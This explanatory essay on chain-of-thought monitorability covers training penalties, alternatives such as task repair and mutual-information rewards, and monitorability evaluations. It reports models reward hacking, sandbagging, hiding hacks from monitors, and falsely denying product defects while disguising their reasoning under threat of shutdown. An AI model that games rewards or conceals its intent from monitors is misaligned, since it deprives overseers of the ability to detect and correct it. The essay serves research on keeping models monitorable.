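OpenAI describes both controllability and performance without written reasoning as imperfect proxies for monitorability. They measure what a model can do, but a developer who relies on the trace needs to know what the model writes when nobody has asked it to leave anything out. A model that can avoid the word "skip" on request may still write it whenever it plans to skip a test. Another model may fail nearly every controllability task and yet have learned, through a penalty, never to mention one particular kind of plan.

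The UK institute makes a similar reservation about its tests of omission, since the models had explicit instructions and it gives no figures for how often they leave things out in ordinary use. Some of its other observations are closer to spontaneous behavior. In a pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of its attempts, and Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew a monitor was watching. These results show that released models, or versions close to release, can take a reader into account. They don't show that the models learned this from a penalty, and a model that writes openly about its reader isn't hiding its awareness of that reader.

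A direct test would compare two versions of a released model that differ only in whether graders saw the reasoning, and would count misbehavior whether or not the reasoning mentions it. OpenAI came closest when it repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, but it compared monitorability scores, which might not reflect the loss of rare statements. People outside the companies can't run such a comparison and have limited information about the results of the companies' own tests. Davies and Bearman proposed that companies disclose four indicators: how natural the reasoning is, how faithfully it reflects what the model does, how much misbehavior monitors detect, and how much the reasoning helps them detect it. Their audit found that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed all four.

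## What can developers do instead of penalizing words?

Developers penalize words to make a trace presentable, to discourage cheating, or both. They can pursue either aim without grading the trace, but all the alternatives have drawbacks, and some have only a little evidence behind them.

### Show users a summary

A developer can keep lines like "Let's hack" away from customers by leaving the trace alone and showing them another model's summary of it. The company's own monitors still read the original. The summary takes an extra model run, and users lose the raw reasoning, which many of them like to see. thezvi suggests two ways to show them more of it. In one, the model first briefly considers, out of users' sight, whether the question is safe to answer in full, and users see the complete reasoning only if it is. In the other, the summarizing model passes the trace on unchanged unless it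 finds something unsafe.

The score for the summary must not count toward the reasoning model's reward, because that would risk the spillover that Drori and colleagues found with penalties on answers. User feedback can have a similar effect. If users see raw traces and the company trains on their ratings, the kinds of reasoning they dislike will become rarer.

### Repair the task

To address the cheating itself, which a summary doesn't do, developers can find and close the loophole when a monitor flags a trace. OpenAI did this with the two hacks that had spread through its coding tasks. Once a task no longer accepts exit(0), that hack fails, so the model gains nothing by describing it differently.

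Repairs also get more out of an imperfect monitor than penalties do. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a faulty task, hacks it every time, and mentions the hack in only 20% of its traces. Under a penalty, the silent 80% of attempts keep their full reward. But the developer needs only one flagged attempt to discover the loophole, and the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.8^16 = 97%

If the model mentions the hack in only 2% of its traces, the chance is still 28%.

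Repairing the tasks where the monitor finds hacking still leaves a weak selection effect. Suppose there are 100 faulty tasks, and the model hacks 80 of them openly and 20 without mentioning it. Repairing the 80 removes most of the reward for hacking, but all the remaining reward goes to hacks the monitor can't detect. Further training then reinforces whatever those attempts have in common, which may include an uninformative trace. Baker and colleagues called this "a very slight evolutionary pressure" and had found no evidence of it in practice. It should be much weaker than a penalty, because the monitor's verdict never lowers the score of an individual attempt. thezvi still counts it as pressure on the trace, and expects it to accumulate each time a developer uses what the monitor found.

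### Penalize the behavior where it can be checked

Developers can easily catch some cheating without reading the trace. They can restore the original tests before scoring an attempt, or score the code on tests the model never saw. A model that cheats then earns the same low reward whether or not its trace mentions the cheating. The check has to examine what the code does, not how the model describes it, because grading the description can also cause spillover.

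Training on outcomes that a program can verify doesn't seem to harm the trace by itself, at least at first. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that such training can make traces more monitorable, probably because the model's reasoning becomes narrower and more predictable. The gains were negligible when the tasks were too hard, and training with longer contexts could reduce them. OpenAI found something similar in two large training runs, where monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little. However, those results date from December 2025. GPT-6 Astra later became harder to monitor, even though its training put no direct pressure on the trace, according to OpenAI.

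The main limitation is coverage. A hidden test catches only the kinds of failure its author thought of, and many tasks, such as giving advice, have no easy and reliable check.

### Keep one measure out of training

Whatever developers include in the reward, it helps to keep a separate measure out of training. If each problem has 40 hidden tests, for example, 20 could count toward the reward and the other 20 could be used only to evaluate the trained model, though this leaves less training signal. In Zhou and Tao's experiment, the hidden tests were kept out of the reward, and only they showed how much each model cheated.

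The reserved measure should differ in kind from the one in the reward. Wong and colleagues' reserved judges were language models, like the judge used in training, and they lost nearly as much accuracy as it did. A hidden test and a model that reads traces would probably miss fewer of the same problems than two language models would.

A reserved measure also wears out if the developer keeps retraining until a model passes. Suppose it misses one cheating model in ten, and that every version of a model cheats. The chance that at least one of ten versions passes is

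1 − 0.9^10 = 65%

The developer used the measure to choose among model versions, even though no version was trained against it. Anyone interpreting a passing result therefore needs to know how many versions failed first.

### Reward traces for being informative

None of these options makes a trace more informative. Anwar and colleagues tried to do that directly in the October 2026 study that partly restored monitoring of a model trained to evade it. They used mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Here it measures how much the trace helps predict the output beyond what the prompt alone can predict.

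To estimate this, they had the model make several attempts at the same prompt. They then calculated how probable each output would be after its own trace and after the traces from the other attempts. The reward for attempt *i* is

$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\log \pi(o_i \mid x, z_i) - \log \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \pi(o_i \mid x, z_k)\right]$$

where *x* is the prompt, *z* a trace, *o* an output, |*o*| its length in tokens, *n* the number of attempts, and π the probability that the model itself assigns.

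Suppose one of four attempts skips a test, and its trace states the plan to do so. The output has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.1 after each of the other three. The average is 0.275, so the quantity in brackets is log(0.8 ÷ 0.275), or about 1.07. If its own trace had been too vague to make the output any more likely than the other traces did, the reward would have been zero.

During training, the researchers capped the reward for the most informative traces in each group so that the model would improve its worst traces rather than its best. They also limited how far the output for a given trace could differ from the original model's.

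They tested the method on three models whose traces had become less informative for different reasons.

| What had degraded the trace | Before the new training | After |
|---|---|---|
| A reward for shorter reasoning (GPT-OSS-120B) | Trace quality of 3.48 out of 4, down from 3.79 | 56% of the loss recovered, with 80% of the saving in tokens kept |
| A reward for evading a monitor (Qwen2.5-7B) | Hacks in 86% of attempts, of which the monitor caught 1.4% | Hacks in 27%, of which it caught 37% |
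| Documents about being monitored (GPT-OSS-120B) | False denials in 56% of cases, of which the monitor caught 40% | False denials in 25%, of which it caught 93% |

The third model handled customer support. It was first trained on invented documents that taught it to conceal product defects, then on others that described a monitor and a threat to shut the model down if its reasoning revealed the concealment. It learned to disguise its reasoning even though nobody had penalized its trace or shown it an example of disguised reasoning.

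The share of cases in which the model misbehaved and the monitor missed it fell from about 85% to 17% for the coding model, and from 34% to under 2% for the customer-support model. Much of this drop came from better behavior. The coding model's rate of real solutions rose from 11% to 49%, and when the researchers combined traces from one version of the model with code from the other, nearly all of the gain came from the traces. The new training apparently made the model more likely to write the kind of reasoning that it already followed with correct code.

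The method also helped a model that nobody had deliberately degraded. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, a monitor read part of the trace and predicted whether the answer would be safe. The monitor's balanced accuracy rose from 64% to 75%, compared with 50% for guessing. On two similar sets, it rose by about 5 percentage points.

### Could a model game this reward?

A model could raise its monitorability score by padding the trace, copying the final answer into it, or inventing a private code. Anwar and colleagues tested for the first two and designed their training to discourage the third. Rewarding length alone worked about as well as their method on the model with compressed reasoning, but not on the other two models. On the harmful requests, their method improved monitoring while shortening the traces. Deleting copied answers from the traces hardly changed the scores.

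A private code is the most worrying possibility here, given what happened with the coin flips. Suppose a model began to write "blue" whenever it was about to hard-code an answer. "Blue" would predict the output very well and earn a high reward. But the original model would not have hard-coded an answer after reading "blue", so the limit on changes in output discourages this code.

This protects only against codes that the model develops during the new training. A model that already used "S" for heads would get no extra reward for going back to "Heads", because the reward depends on how well the model itself predicts the output from its trace, and it can do that equally well with either word. Anwar and colleagues treat legibility as a separate problem that their objective doesn't address. The objective also can't improve traces when the model's output never varies, since every trace then predicts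 the output equally well.

The training uses no monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to evade. This is an advantage over a penalty, though not a guarantee. The researchers say it is not yet known how well the gains would survive further training or deliberate attempts at evasion. Extending the method to agents that take many steps would also require more and more resources. So far, the method is a promising way to repair traces in models much weaker than the best current ones.

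### Measure monitorability before and after

A developer who tries any of these methods needs to know how it affected the trace. OpenAI's evaluations, which produced the monitorability score used in its grading investigation, come in three types. Intervention tests change the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and measure whether a monitor can tell from the trace that the change affected the answer. Process tests use problems with only a few valid solutions and measure whether a monitor can identify the one the model used. Outcome-property tests measure whether a monitor can predict something independently measurable, such as a reward hack.

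The developer runs the same tests with the same monitor before and after the change in training. Longer traces tend to be easier to monitor, so a model may score worse merely because it now writes less. OpenAI therefore compares models at similar lengths. The GPT-6 Astra model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports lower monitorability than GPT-5.6 Sol "across most output token lengths", so shorter traces can't fully explain that model's decline.

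Chance can also create a false decline. Suppose a model gives a certain wrong answer in 15 of 30 attempts when the prompt hints at it, and in 6 of 30 when it doesn't. The hint then accounts for roughly 9 of the 15, and a good monitor should find evidence of its influence in at least that share of the traces. But if a hint has no effect, the difference will still be positive about half the time by chance, and the test would then mark a trace as uninformative because it doesn't mention an influence that never existed.

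*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by using 60% of the attempts to decide whether the hint had a real effect and the rest to calculate the score. The correction changed one of OpenAI's own results, an apparent fall in monitorability late in a large training run, on a test in which models deliberately underperform. The model had nearly stopped underperforming, and from about step 600 there were too few real cases to report a score.

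OpenAI released most of the test data with that post in April 2026, leaving out the tests that use private or restricted data. It also promised to report monitorability in the system cards of its future leading reasoning models. Other developers have begun to use the tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, applies them to the model Beam and finds that it matches GLM-5.3-Flash on the process tests.

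A stable score is still limited evidence. Each test covers one known property, so a model could stop mentioning something that no test covers, as Redwood Research feared with rare remarks about power. Intervention tests of this kind also count only changes in the outcome, so they miss cases where the intervention changes the reasoning but not the result. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) notes the same gap in its own definition. And as models misbehave less often in tests, monitors have less misbehavior to detect.

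### Should anyone train on the trace at all?

thezvi allows no exceptions to the rule against training on the trace or on anything that developers use to interpret it. Part of the argument is about incentives. A penalty makes a model look better immediately, while much of the harm comes later and falls on other people, so a company will be tempted to use it too often. Baker and colleagues' advice is conditional. They recommend leaving traces unrestricted until researchers find a way to optimize them without teaching models to hide their intent.

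The best-known case for supervising reasoning is OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), which describes how the company trained its early reasoning models to follow its safety rules. The researchers put the relevant rules in the prompt, collected responses whose traces discussed them, and then removed the rules from the prompt. They trained the model to imitate the best of these examples, including the traces, and then used reinforcement learning with a reward model that had access to the rules. The resulting model, o1, resisted harmful requests better than GPT-4o and also refused fewer harmless ones.

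That comparison can't isolate the effect of supervising the trace, because o1 and GPT-4o differ in many other ways. It also measured answers, and a model could discuss a rule in its trace without being guided by it. Most leading models were fairly monitorable in OpenAI's later tests, which included o3 and other models from the same series, and this is mildly reassuring.

Process supervision, which rewards good steps of reasoning as well as good answers, is another form of training on the chain of thought. The online discussion *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* suggests that process supervision might make models easier to monitor by encouraging them to write down all of their reasoning. This is plausible if the grader rewards complete explanations. But if the grader also penalizes steps that look bad, the model has the same incentive to leave them out as under a word penalty.

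It matters what the training rewards. Penalizing the word "hack" removes text that the developer needs to see, and there is fairly strong evidence against doing it. Training a model to imitate examples that discuss safety rules adds text, and nobody has shown that this causes similar harm, though few have looked. Mutual-information training also breaks thezvi's rule, but in small experiments it made traces more useful. The best argument for the strict rule may be that it is simple. OpenAI and Anthropic both broke their own versions of it by accident, and a policy with exceptions would be harder to check.

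A proposal in the same discussion, meant to satisfy both sides, would let companies train on traces but use a model internally only if it could not complete difficult sabotage without a monitor catching it, even after a serious effort to bring out that ability. One person replied that disputes over whether a model had passed would come after the company had paid to train it, when the pressure to use it would be greatest. The tests would also cover only the behaviors someone had thought to look for. The same person suggested adding rules about model design, or having companies publish monitorability results confirmed by an outside party. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability* also calls for regular publication and outside review. Publication seems the easiest of these to adopt, and it would give both sides evidence they currently lack.

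### The monitorability tax

OpenAI uses the term "monitorability tax" for what a developer gives up to get a model that is easier to monitor. The company trained models of different sizes and found that a smaller model that reasons at length can be nearly as capable as a larger one that reasons briefly, and much easier to monitor, but it uses more computation. If the smaller model costs a fifth as much per token but writes eight times as many tokens, each answer costs 1.6 times as much. Users also wait longer unless the smaller model writes eight times as fast. OpenAI trained each model only once and tested them mainly on mathematics, science and coding, so the size of the tax elsewhere is uncertain.

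Anwar and colleagues recovered more than half of the quality lost to shorter reasoning while giving up only a fifth of the savings. Developers can also ask the model follow-up questions, such as whether it used a hint, but only about the responses that need a closer look. In OpenAI's preliminary tests, this improved monitoring, and the model's reasoning about the follow-up questions revealed more than its answers to them. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports a "significant compute cost" for monitoring all outside use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools.

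The developer bears these costs first and can pass some of them on to customers through higher prices or slower answers. Both also benefit, because a company can rely more on a model it can check. thezvi thinks many users would gladly pay several times as much for a 10% gain in reliability, which would make a moderate extra cost worth paying out of self-interest alone. But monitorability also benefits other people, including anyone an undetected failure would harm. A company that weighs only its own costs and benefits will therefore tend to spend too little on monitorability, especially if its competitors spend nothing.

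For this reason, *Astra is hard to monitor* argues for an explicit agreement among the leading companies, or at least matching public commitments. The Frontier Model Forum already advises developers to prefer, other things being equal, designs in which a model has to write out long reasoning, until methods for reading a model's internals are equally informative. OpenAI says in Astra's system card that it will not accept a further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models' good behavior generalizes, but it has not said what that limit is.
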